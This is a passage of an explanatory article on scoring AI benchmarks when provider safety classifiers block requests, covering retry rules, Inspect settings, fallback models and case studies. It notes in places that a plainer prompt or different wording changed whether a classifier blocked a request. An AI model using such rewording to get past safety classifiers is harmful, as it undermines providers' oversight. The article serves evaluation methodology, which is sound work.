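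Evaluators can also have the tested model label its own refusals. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules and required answers in a fixed format that included an explicit way to decline. A program can count those refusals without interpreting prose. The format doesn't help with a provider block, because the response is empty.

For a hosted model, it therefore makes sense to check the returned code first and then examine the text of any reply with a normal code. A phrase list is good enough for a first pass if someone reads samples of both the replies it flagged and those it didn't.

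### When is it fair to try again?

Resending a question after a server overload corrects a fault, because the model never had a chance to answer and the overload had nothing to do with the question. Resending a blocked question is more problematic because filters don't always make the same decision about the same question.

Shao and colleagues retried the first four requests that OpenAI rejected, once each, and all four returned valid answers. They then changed their rules to record such rejections as refusals without a retry. OpenAI rejected nine more requests, and for each the team filled in the probability that the prompt had given as a starting point, much like crediting a blind guess. Some or all of the nine might have succeeded on a retry, but four successes out of four is thin evidence, since that result would not be very surprising even if only half of all such retries worked. How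 these rejections were handled made little difference in this study. The team had sent 57,600 requests to hosted models, and leaving out the questions with missing answers changed one of the two main results from 0.259 to 0.258 and the other by even less.

Potash found the opposite pattern at Moonshot. The filter blocked ten identical requests in a row after letting the same prompt through twice. It also stopped seven of the eight largest games. A game of that size sends the full set of paragraphs eleven times, so in the game that finished, the filter passed them eleven times in a row. If it had passed each request with a 50% chance, this would happen about once in 2,000 games. More likely the filter's decisions come in runs, perhaps because Moonshot's system changes from hour to hour. Several quick retries may then reveal little more than one would, and a retry the next day might reveal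 more.

Because of this, Potash's search for the offending paragraphs required only one block to count text as blocked, but three passes in a row to count it as passing. This rule suits a search because one mistaken pass sends the program into the wrong half of the material. In scoring, however, the evaluator needs to decide what a second attempt means.

Whether to retry a blocked request depends on where the request stopped and what the score is meant to describe. If an input filter rejected the question, a retry gives the model its first attempt, which is reasonable in a test of the underlying model. In a test of the service that customers get, the first block is already the result. If the model declined, or a filter withheld its finished answer, a retry gives the model a second attempt, which models that answered wrongly the first time don't get.

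Retrying after refusals can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose a model declines at random 30% of the time and gets 60% of its other answers right. With one attempt per question, its strict accuracy is 42%. With up to three retries after a refusal, it answers more than 99% of the questions and scores almost 60%. The retries would move it ahead of a model that never declines and gets 50% right.

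So the retry limit should be the same for every model, and the evaluator should keep the results of the first attempts. Epstein treats unreadable replies as real model behaviour and doesn't rerun them at all. Another reason to limit retries is that each retry of a blocked security question may count towards OpenAI's limits on suspicious-looking traffic.

### What Inspect does

Many of these choices are default settings in the software that runs the test. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluation framework Inspect, describes what happens when Anthropic's classifiers stop a request. Inspect converts Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" into `content_filter` and, by default, treats the refusal like any other model output. The sample, Inspect's term for one test question or task, is then scored and typically gets zero, which the documentation calls "indistinguishable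 from a genuine failure of the task".

In other words, an evaluator who changes nothing will usually publish strict accuracy, perhaps without knowing that there were any blocks.

The default number of retries, set by `retry_refusals`, depends on which of Inspect's ready-made agents the evaluator picks. `react()` defaults to no retries, so it stops at the first block. `deepagent()` defaults to three, so it stops only after four blocks in a row at the same step. This difference could matter a great deal on long tasks. If a task takes 20 calls to the model and each call has a 2% chance of a random block, `react()` would finish without being stopped by a block about 67% of the time, while `deepagent()` would nearly always finish. The extra retries don't help if the filter blocks the same content every time.

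With `fail_on_refusal` on, a block raises an error instead of silently scoring zero. The error message gives the model, its role in the test and the category of the refusal, such as "cyber" or "bio". Inspect normally stops the whole run at the first error, so an evaluator who wants the remaining questions answered must also set it to continue after errors. The log then records blocked samples as errors rather than failed attempts. Averaging only the scored samples from such a run gives something close to answered-only accuracy, because the blocks are left out instead of counted as zeros.

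When the evaluator turns the setting on for the whole run, it also applies to any judge model, so a block on the judge fails the sample even if the tested model answered properly. The evaluator can exempt the judge. Some agent programs catch every error that occurs when they call a model. If such a program runs in the same process as Inspect, it can catch the refusal error too, and the sample then continues instead of failing.

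Both settings check only for `content_filter`, so neither responds when a model declines in its own words. Kassianik and colleagues, who ran their tests in Inspect, had to add their phrase detector to catch such refusals.

Even under the defaults, Inspect attaches the stop reason to the model's output, together with the category and a readable explanation, and counts refusals. An evaluator who discovers the problem after the run can use the log to separate the blocks from the real failures, which readers can't do from the published score alone.

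### The rules that benchmarks write down

Some recent benchmarks state in advance what they will do with each kind of non-answer.

| Source | Test or tool | Model declines | Filter returns no answer | Technical failure | Unreadable reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xun and colleagues | JMed48k | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Daniel and colleagues | Benchy | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
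| Kassianik and colleagues | Cybench | Failure, also reported | Failure, also reported | Failure | Failure |
| Epstein | AusClinBench | Not correct, also reported | Left out | Left out, reported | Left out, reported |

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the simplest rule in *JMed48k*, which tested models on 12,484 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. They count anything other than a correct answer as wrong, including server errors and missing results, so every model's score has the same denominator. They say this stops a model from raising its accuracy by abstaining on hard questions. That is a good reason to penalise abstaining, but not to count server errors as wrong answers.

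Their rule also penalises some sensible behaviour. In one experiment, they removed the images from questions that needed them. GPT-5 sometimes returned a correctly formatted reply that gave no answer and noted in Japanese that the figure was missing. Xun and colleagues counted such replies as wrong in the main results and examined them separately by forcing the model to guess.

Kassianik and colleagues count technical failures for a better reason. They want to measure the model and its provider together as a working system. On Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges that each model attempted three times, MiniMax M3 scored 76.5% with six provider failures counted against it, and would have scored about 81% without those six runs.

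One team of evaluators stops a run at the first refusal they detect and scores whatever the agent has produced so far. On Cybench, they count a refused run as a failure and publish the number of refusals next to the success rate. On BOTS v1, their second test, which has 31 questions about security incidents, they count a refusal anywhere in the transcript, even if a later or retried attempt got the right answer. An evaluator can therefore add refusals to successes on Cybench without counting a run twice, but on BOTS v1 the two can overlap.

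*Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) specifies a general language for writing benchmarks. For each question, it keeps both a score and the value that counts toward the average. When a question fails, the score is `null`, meaning no score, and the value is zero. The sample results file has 100 questions, 96 valid outputs and an overall score of 0.86, which implies an average of about 0.90 on the valid outputs (86/96).

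Benchy has no separate status for refusals, however. A filter that returns an error produces an `execution_error`, the same status as a timeout. If the model refuses in its own words, the status depends on the answer format. If the question calls for one of several fixed labels, "I can't help with that" is an `invalid_output`. If it calls for free text, the same sentence is a valid but wrong output, so it would be among the 96. Neither refusal adds to the strict score, but only the free-text one counts in the average over valid outputs.

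Epstein excludes calls that return nothing and replies that the program can't read from the score, reports both kinds of failure, and calculates what the score would be if they counted as wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored 82.2% on 135 questions. It gave unreadable replies to two more, and counting those as wrong would lower its score to 81.0%. The two unreadable replies were formatting failures with no sign of a filter, but the same calculation would work for blocks.

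Epstein also declined to score one model, Qwen 3.8 27B. It returned 67 empty replies out of 284, and Epstein judged that any score would rest on a biased subset of the questions. Its coverage was 76.4%, almost exactly the share of questions that Krishnappa and colleagues kept after their phrase search and used for their main results.

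## How much has the choice changed published results?

Evaluators already faced this choice in December 2023, when Google released its first Gemini models. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared Gemini Pro with two OpenAI models and an open-weight one. The tests included MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option questions on 57 subjects. With Google's safety filters on, Gemini Pro answered more than 95% of the questions in most subjects, but only 85% on moral scenarios and 28% on human sexuality.

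Google let customers turn these filters off, and Akter and colleagues reported their MMLU results with the filters off. With them on, strict accuracy in human sexuality could have been at most 28%, barely better than guessing. The effect on the whole test would have been small, because the missing answers in those two subjects lower coverage by only about 1.5 percentage points if every subject counts equally.

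Blocks did change a ranking in the same team's translation test, which went from English into 20 languages. Gemini Pro blocked more than half of the responses in 12 of them, mostly languages with relatively little training text. The test was scored with chrF, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation. Gemini Pro led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 53.3 to 52.4 on the other eight languages but trailed it by 21.7 to 40.0 on all 20. Akter and colleagues published both comparisons, and they limit their praise of Gemini's translations to the languages it supports. The eight languages were also easier, since GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged only about 32 on the other 12.

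### A benchmark with 3,696 blocks

By late 2026, blocks could affect a much larger part of a test. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models could stand in for a computer system by predicting its responses. Developers often train AI agents in practice environments, which are hard to keep stable on a large scale, and such models could replace some of them. In each of the 1,632 tasks, the model sees a history of actions and responses, then has to predict the response to one last action. In one game, for instance, the player tries to craft another item after using up a quota, so the correct response is an error message. The team got the correct responses by running the actions in the actual environments.

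The 20 models made 32,640 attempts, one per task. Anthropic's classifiers stopped 3,696 of them, all by four Claude models. The other 16 models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, had no blocks. Anthropic gave "violative cyber content" as the reason for 99.4% of the blocks. The tasks involve databases, business software, text games, scientific calculations and customer service, so most or all of these blocks were probably false alarms. Anthropic names only the policy area, though, so Saban and colleagues couldn't tell what in a task had triggered a block.

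Their main results count blocks as failures, on the grounds that a simulator that returns nothing can't be used for training. An appendix gives the answered-only figures. The last column of this table shows the top of the score range, calculated from their counts.

| Model | Blocked tasks | Block rate | Strict accuracy | Answered-only accuracy | If every blocked task were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
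| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 41.36% | 26.35% | 44.93% | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 40.93% | 21.63% | 36.62% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 | 63.97% | 15.93% | 44.22% | 79.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 80.21% | 7.29% | 36.84% | 87.5% |

Under the strict rule, Opus 5.5 comes third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (49.57%) and xAI's Grok 4.6 (28.13%). It would overtake Grok if it solved 30 of its 675 blocked tasks, so it is very likely the better of the two at these tasks. To catch Astra, it would have to solve 379 of them, or 56%, but it solved 45% of the tasks it answered. The other three Claude models would also have to do better on their blocked tasks than on their answered ones to catch Astra. Astra's lead therefore looks fairly safe, even though its score falls inside all four Claude models' ranges.

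Fable 5 moves the most, rising from 18th place to fourth if these four models get their answered-only scores and the others keep their existing scores. Saban and colleagues warn against reading the figures this way, because each model's answered-only score depends on which tasks it answered.

The two Fable models also change places. Fable 5.1 scored about three times as high as Fable 5 under the strict rule, but slightly lower on answered-only accuracy, 36.62% to 36.84%. Fable 5 solved 119 of the 323 tasks it answered, and would have been behind on that measure too if it had solved one fewer.

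The reversal also depends on how the evaluator treats cut-offs. On 82 tasks that no filter stopped, Fable 5.1 used up its limit of 65,536 output tokens without giving an answer. The answered-only figures exclude only blocked tasks, so these 82 still count as wrong. Without them, Fable 5.1 scores 40.0% (353/882) and is ahead again, since Fable 5 had no such failures and its score stays the same. The strict ranking greatly exaggerates the difference between the two models, and the answered-only ranking gives no good reason to prefer Fable 5.

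Leaving out blocks also doesn't remove every reply in which a model made no attempt. On 285 of 357 especially long tasks, GPT-6 Sol wrote that it couldn't work out the answer, or something similar. Saban and colleagues identify refusals only by the filter's code, so these replies count as wrong answers. Excluding them would raise Sol's score from 25.0% to 30.3%. Counting them as wrong seems right if the model is admitting that it can't do the task.

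### Code, games and long prompts

The classifiers blocked code tasks on GlobeBench much more often than games. They stopped Fable 5.1 on 374 of the 526 code tasks (71%) and 11 of the 334 games (3%). For Opus 5.5, the figures were 56% and 16%. Fable 5.1 came 16th of the 20 models on code and second on games, where it finished eight tasks behind Astra. It would have come first on games if it had solved nine of the 11 that were blocked.

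Two of the models also had more blocks on tasks with long histories. Saban and colleagues measured how many turns separate the last action from the earlier event that decides the answer, a distance that closely tracks the length of the prompt (a rank correlation of 0.94). This table compares block rates on either side of 40 turns:

| Model | Up to 40 turns | More than 40 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
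| Claude Fable 5 | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 40.9% |

A longer prompt gives a classifier more text that might look suspicious, which could explain the first two rows. But the long tasks also tested different skills, so length may not be the cause. The pattern had almost disappeared in the two newer models, both from September 2026.

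Because the blocks were so uneven, Saban and colleagues checked whether they had affected a central finding, that models do much worse when the deciding event is far back. The blocks made little difference to this finding. Among tasks testing the same skill, when the event was more than 40 turns back, success was 25.1 points lower with all 20 models and 26.7 points lower without the four Claude models. When the comparison was limited to tasks built from the same template, the gap disappeared with or without the Claude models.

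Other comparisons changed more when the four Claude models were excluded. Games were the easiest type of task for the full set of models (27.8% versus 25.5% for business software), but business software was slightly easier than games for the other 16 (25.6% versus 25.3%). Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built specially for this kind of simulation, beat the median general-purpose model on 5 of 19 skills with the Claude models included, but on only 2 without them. Scoring blocks as failures had lowered the median, which made a model with no blocks look better.

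### From last to first on medical questions

Even a fairly modest block rate can decide the order on a test where the leading models are close together. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, compared Fable 5 with GPT-5 and two older Claude models. They counted a reply as refused if it carried Anthropic's refusal code or matched a list of phrases, and published the scores both ways. These are their results on three text benchmarks:

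| Test | Fable 5 refused or blocked | Fable 5, strict | Fable 5, answered-only | Best of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA, questions on research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text, specialist exam questions | 305 of 2,450 | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

The other models refused at most 0.4% of these questions, so their scores are nearly the same under either rule. Fable 5 ranks last on MedQA and PubMedQA when refusals count as wrong, and first under the other rule. Okonkwo and colleagues' figures show that it was first on MedXpertQA Text even with every refusal counted as wrong, although they write that it went from last to first on every benchmark where it refused often.

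Fable 5's lead on PubMedQA is more convincing than its lead on MedQA. To pass the best of the other three models on PubMedQA, it would need to get 117 of its 200 missing answers right, or 59%, and it got 81% of the rest right. On MedQA, it would need about 208 of the missing 222, or 94%. It got 96.6% of the answered questions right, but a slightly lower rate on the blocked ones would leave GPT-5 ahead.

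### When almost nothing gets through

In the most extreme cases, the filter stops nearly everything. On *EnigmaForge*, for example, Fable 5.1 answered only 14 of 600 puzzles. Each puzzle is a set of invented documents, such as receipts, letters and logbook pages, from which the model has to work out hidden facts (who signed for which crate, for example) and then take the action that a rule in the documents requires. A program proves that every puzzle has exactly one solution. The benchmark ranks models by the F1 score of the facts they recover.

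Fable 5.1 ranks last of 25 models or close to first, depending on whether the puzzles it didn't answer count as zeros. Its F1 over all 600 puzzles was 0.023, far below the next lowest score of 0.573. But its overall score implies an average of at least 0.96 on the 14 puzzles it answered, about level with GPT-6 Sol, which led the ranking with 0.966.

The benchmark's author, Daniel Eisner, calls scores like this one "lower bounds". Each blocked puzzle counts as zero, the lowest possible F1, so Fable 5.1 could not have scored below 0.023 without the filter. Eisner says the report flags such rows instead of ranking them as zeros, but the main table sorts models by F1 over all 600 puzzles, which puts Fable 5.1 at the bottom.

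The 14 answers show that the model can solve some of these puzzles, including several of the hardest, but they are very weak evidence of its rank. Fable 5.1 got every fact right and took the correct action on 10 of them. If the 14 had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole test would run from about 45% to 88%, which covers every rank from first to about ninth. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 14 were the ones the filter let through, not a random sample.

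Okonkwo and colleagues had a similar problem with RareBench, which asks for the most likely rare diseases given a list of symptoms. Anthropic blocked Fable 5 on 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and one other reply was unreadable. The model put the right disease first in four of the remaining six, or 67%. The best of the other models scored 28% on the full test. When the team sent the blocked cases again with a plainer prompt, 104 got through, and Fable 5 put the right disease first in 39% of those. The filter had selected both sets of cases and the prompts differed, so neither figure is a good estimate for the full test, and the result from the first six was a poor guide even to the next 104.

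In EnigmaForge, the way a puzzle was written also affected whether the filter blocked it. Each puzzle family includes a version that states the logic in formal notation. The filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on all 120 of these, but on only 56 of the 480 versions written in prose. The underlying puzzles were the same, so something about the notation or its wording must have set off the blocks.

### Blocks partway through a biology task

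A long task gives a filter more chances to block the model, which may already have done much of the work. LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks the day the model was released. It recorded many refusals across 10,552 runs, including on all of its long tasks and on 93 of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP.

On LatchBio's biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests the input classifier blocked the requests. On the other tests, most came after the model had started its analysis. In a typical mid-analysis refusal, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these refusals, it had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on individual cells. LatchBio infers that the model was looking at the raw data before the block, so the data may have triggered some blocks even when the question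 was acceptable.

Refusal rates also depended heavily on the software around the model. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's own Claude Code, so its strict score couldn't exceed about 51% in Pi or 83% in Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tried, whereas Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on all the tests outside biosecurity. An evaluator who uses one agent program for every model may favour some of them without knowing it.

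LatchBio decided that it couldn't fairly measure the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 had answered fewer tasks and the tasks differed in difficulty, so it described individual answers instead. In one task, which asked for the number of large changes in a person's DNA, Fable 5.1 correctly left out changes shorter than 50 letters and Opus 5 didn't. Examples like this are evidence of what a model can do, but not of how often it does it.

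### Tests where blocks hardly matter

Many benchmarks have too few blocks for the scoring rule to matter much. In *NeMo*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked models to find particular moments in videos lasting from a few seconds to over an hour. On the 2,053 human-checked questions, GPT-4o refused 0.49%, three Gemini models refused between 1.4% and 1.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max refused 4.19%. On short videos, the weakest of these hosted models scored 48.8 and the best open-weight model scored 29.7, so no way of scoring the refusals could close the gap between the two groups.

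The choice of rule can still change close rankings. GPT-4o came second on the short videos with 67.74, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash with 67.37. If those scores count refusals as failures, and if refusals were equally common at every video length, leaving them out would put Gemini ahead, with about 68.7 to GPT-4o's 68.1. In CRADLE Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell one post behind an open-weight model once the 14 blocked posts counted as errors. Comparing the difference in block rates with the difference in scores helps show whether the rule could affect a ranking. If two models are ten points apart and their block rates differ by one percentage point, the choice is very unlikely to change their order.

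### Subject, model and date

Much of this variation comes from the subject of the test. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks on pathogens but never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave it 21 ordinary programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, three times each. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, so blocks can have caused at most five failures.

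A sensitive subject doesn't always lead to blocks, however. Endor Labs, a software security company, had Fable 5 fix 200 security vulnerabilities and found no safety refusals. Sharshar and colleagues, whose test included harmful jokes, got blocked or empty responses on well under 1% of their samples. By contrast, GlobeBench, which uses simulated databases and office systems, had thousands of blocks. Evaluators can't safely predict the block rate from the topic, so they should run a small trial first.

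The choice of model matters at least as much, even within one company. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 EnigmaForge puzzles. Opus 5.5 answered 591 of them, although classifiers blocked it on 41% of GlobeBench. Fable 5 was blocked on 80% of GlobeBench and 34% of EnigmaForge, whereas Fable 5.1 was blocked on 41% of GlobeBench and 98% of EnigmaForge. A single figure for how heavily a provider filters a model could not have predicted the results on both benchmarks.

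The date of a result matters because a provider can change a filter without changing the model's name. Okonkwo and colleagues published their medical results in July 2026, a month before the update that, according to Anthropic, removed most of Fable 5's biology fallbacks. The same questions might well have produced fewer blocks in September. By contrast, Mercor, which runs the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, found that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower after Anthropic brought it back with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, even though Claude Opus 4.8 was answering the blocked requests.

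## What if another model answers in place of the blocked one?

Anthropic lets a second Claude model answer when a classifier blocks the first. The evaluator then gets a usable answer, though the model under test didn't write it. A score that includes such answers is a fallback-assisted score and depends on both models.

Suppose Birch, the invented model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 blocked, has a fallback that gets 12 of the blocked questions right. Its fallback-assisted score is 72%, ahead of Alder's 64%. With a weaker fallback that gets only 3 of them right, Birch scores 63% and falls behind Alder, even though Birch's own 80 answers are the same.

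### How a request reaches the second model

In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, the switch is automatic. On the API, developers have to ask for it. Anthropic describes the API version roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator's program sends a question to Fable 5, say, with the `fallbacks` setting on. The program can name up to three other Claude models, which the API tries in order, or it can choose "default" and let Anthropic pick one.
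2. A safety classifier declines the request. Nothing else triggers a fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the program gets the usual error, and if Fable 5 declines in its own words, that text is the answer.
3. The API runs the same request on the second model. If every model on the list declines, the program gets the last one's refusal.
4. The answer comes back as a single message. Its `model` field names the model that wrote it, a marker shows where the hand-over happened and which category of content triggered it, and a usage record lists every attempt.

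Under the default setting, Anthropic picks the second model according to the category of the block, and it can change its picks. Two runs of the same benchmark a few months apart could therefore use different second models, so an evaluator who wants repeatable results should specify the second model. By default, refusals in the reasoning extraction category stand because that category has no recommended second model.

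If the second model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the first model's refusal instead of a fallback answer. An evaluator who sends thousands of questions at once could therefore get fallback answers to some blocked questions and refusals to others, for reasons unrelated to their content.

An evaluator's choice of software can determine the scoring rule without the evaluator intending it. With default settings, testing Fable 5 in Claude Code produces a fallback-assisted score, while testing it through Inspect produces strict accuracy.

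### Hand-overs in the middle of a task

A classifier can interrupt the first model partway through an answer. If the program uses streaming, in which text arrives as the model writes it, the second model receives the partial text and continues from it, so the final answer contains text from both models. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning. The streaming setting therefore changes what evaluators are testing, though most probably think of it as a technical detail.

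Streaming also makes it easier to credit the wrong model. The first event in the stream contains the name of the model that the program requested, and it is sent before a classifier interrupts. A program that reads the name only from that event will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

Sticky routing, as Anthropic calls it, further complicates long tasks. After a conversation falls back to another model, the API sends later turns straight to that model for about an hour. This avoids the cost of attempts that a classifier would probably block again. If an agent needs 40 steps for a task and opens a file at step 6 that triggers a block, Fable 5 writes the first five steps and Opus 4.8 may well write the other 35, including many that no classifier would have stopped.

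Those later steps carry no hand-over marker, because no model declined them. A program that counts markers would find one hand-over and could easily credit Opus with only one step. The `model` field and the usage record both show which model wrote each step, so the evaluator needs to check one of them on every turn. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, and the first model may return at any point. The API identifies a conversation by a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of its text so far, so a second attempt at the same task within the hour might also go straight to Opus.

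Hand-overs are common in agent tests. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Something the agent reads during a task can trigger the hand-over. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe monitors Opus 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output.

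When a model is blocked partway through a task, users are better off if another model takes over than if the work stops. LatchBio's biology tasks were often blocked after the analysis had begun, and it recommends turning on a fallback to avoid losing progress. But it is hard for an evaluator to attribute the result to either model when Fable began the task and Opus finished it.

### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

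When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, evaluators handled its fallbacks in several ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a single blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. That score put Fable 5 first, almost 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

Readers can use that figure to check some of the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Fable 5's strict accuracy is therefore between 44%, if Opus got all of those right, and 53%, if it got none right. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% by itself. If it did about as well on the questions it took over, it supplied roughly 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still be first at about 49%. The overall ranking is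 harder to check because the share of tasks that fell back is larger than Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5.

Vals AI, another benchmarking company, also ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four tests as mainly affected: Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA Diamond, MMLU Pro and MMMU. Fable 5 ranked first on three of the four, and Opus's answers contributed to its score on all three.

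The exception was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which Fable 5 came second with 93.18%. Vals AI also published scores that count every refusal as a failure. Under that scoring, Fable 5 fell to 55.56% and 94th place, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

The 37.6-point gap between the two scores is the share of all the questions that Opus answered correctly, so Opus must have handled at least 37.6% of the test. It can't have handled more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 got 55.56% right without help. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself was therefore at least 89%, far higher than its 94th-place ranking suggests. The 93.18% is also a poor measure of Fable 5, because Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind it.

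Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone from those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates:

| | Untouched tasks | Diverted tasks | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.8% | | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | | |

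GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the untouched tasks as on the whole test, so the diverted tasks can't have been much harder for it than the rest. Fable 5's 17.6% on the diverted tasks is also close to what Opus 4.8 scored by itself on the untouched ones. Most of Fable 5's drop on the diverted tasks therefore probably comes from the change of model.

However, these figures are not quite consistent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but a total of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% were diverted. If 35% had been diverted, the total would be 21.0%. The 35% and 15% may count different things, such as tasks with any refusal and tasks where Opus did a substantial part of the work.

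ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, is the extreme case, because Fable 5's classifiers blocked all of it. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's strict accuracy would be zero, and its answered-only accuracy would be undefined because it answered no tasks. If Opus 4.8 answered in its place, Fable 5 would get about the same score as Opus 4.8, even though it might have contributed nothing to the answers.

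Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 only on the 917 scenarios that both completed, where Fable 5 led by 92.9 to 92.0. Fable 5 had refused another 26 that Opus finished, and Tessl warns that the near-tie covers only the work Fable 5 did not refuse. Counting those 26 as zero would lower Fable 5 to 90.3. If Opus did about as well on them as on the rest, that would put Opus ahead, while substituting Opus's answers for the refusals would keep Fable 5 in the lead at 92.9.

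### SRE Bench: four numbers from one run

Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with two fallbacks, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and this time published both sets of scores on launch day. These are the results from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026):

| Test | With fallback | Assisted tasks count as failures | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
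| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | 0.96 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | 0.84 |

SRE Bench has 262 tasks, and an Opus model helped with 195 of them. That count makes it possible to work backwards from the percentages to the number of tasks solved, 60 with fallback and 28 without. The other 32 successes were on assisted tasks. This gives four rates:

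- 60/262 = 22.9%, the fallback-assisted score
- 28/262 = 10.7%, strict accuracy
- 28/67 = 41.8%, the success rate on tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone
- 32/195 = 16.4%, the success rate on assisted tasks

A customer with the same fallbacks could expect 22.9% on this kind of work, while a customer without them would get roughly 10.7%, because a task would normally end at the block. Vals AI's leaderboard uses the 22.9% figure, which ranks Fable 5.1 tenth of 37 models.

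The 41.8% is the only one of the four scores that measures Fable 5.1's work alone, and it covers just a quarter of the test. It is nearly twice the published score, but it may overstate the model's ability, because the 67 tasks the classifiers let through may have been easier than the rest.

The low success rate on assisted tasks fits that explanation, but it also fits two others. The Opus models may be worse at these tasks than Fable 5.1, or the hand-over may lower the success rate if the second model has to continue a half-finished task. An evaluator could help separate these explanations by running the two Opus models alone on all 262 tasks. If they also did much better on Fable's 67 than on the other 195, the assisted tasks are probably harder.

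The fallback-assisted score is also not an upper limit on what Fable 5.1 could score without the filter. If Fable 5.1 had solved all 195 assisted tasks itself, it would have scored 85%. Its score without the filter could be almost anywhere between 10.7% and 85%, and the fallback-assisted score doesn't narrow that range.

The problem is milder in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Opus helped on 23 of the 267 tasks, and 16 of those succeeded (70%), compared with 211 of the 244 that Fable 5.1 did alone (86%). The published score of 85.02% is close to Fable 5.1's 86% because Opus helped on few tasks and most of those succeeded.

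### Why an average hides the effect

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, treating refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score by 37.6 points but its Vals Index score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A fall on one test lowers an index in proportion to that test's weight, so GPQA Diamond can't have made up more than about 0.6% of the Vals Index and presumably wasn't included.

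Fable 5's safeguards hardly mattered for most of the work the index covers, and someone who saw only the index would reasonably conclude that they hardly mattered overall. A chemist choosing a model would get a very different impression from GPQA Diamond.

A fallback model hides the effect of blocks on the score, even before any averaging. Without a fallback, each block lowers the score by whatever the blocked model would have earned on that question. A fallback reduces that loss to the difference between the two models' scores, which may be small. If Opus 4.8 does almost as well as Fable 5 on a test, the classifiers could redirect half the questions to Opus 4.8 and the score would barely change.

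### When the filter changes and the model stays the same

seconds0, a small test of Fable 5's classifier, found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The block rate applies only to the day of the test, and seconds0 warns that the results may not hold once Anthropic retunes the classifier.

Mercor's two tests of Fable 5 give the clearest example of what retuning can do. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported on the original release. Anthropic soon had to withdraw the model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the results of a retest in July, after the model had returned with its stricter cybersecurity classifier:

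| Test | June | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
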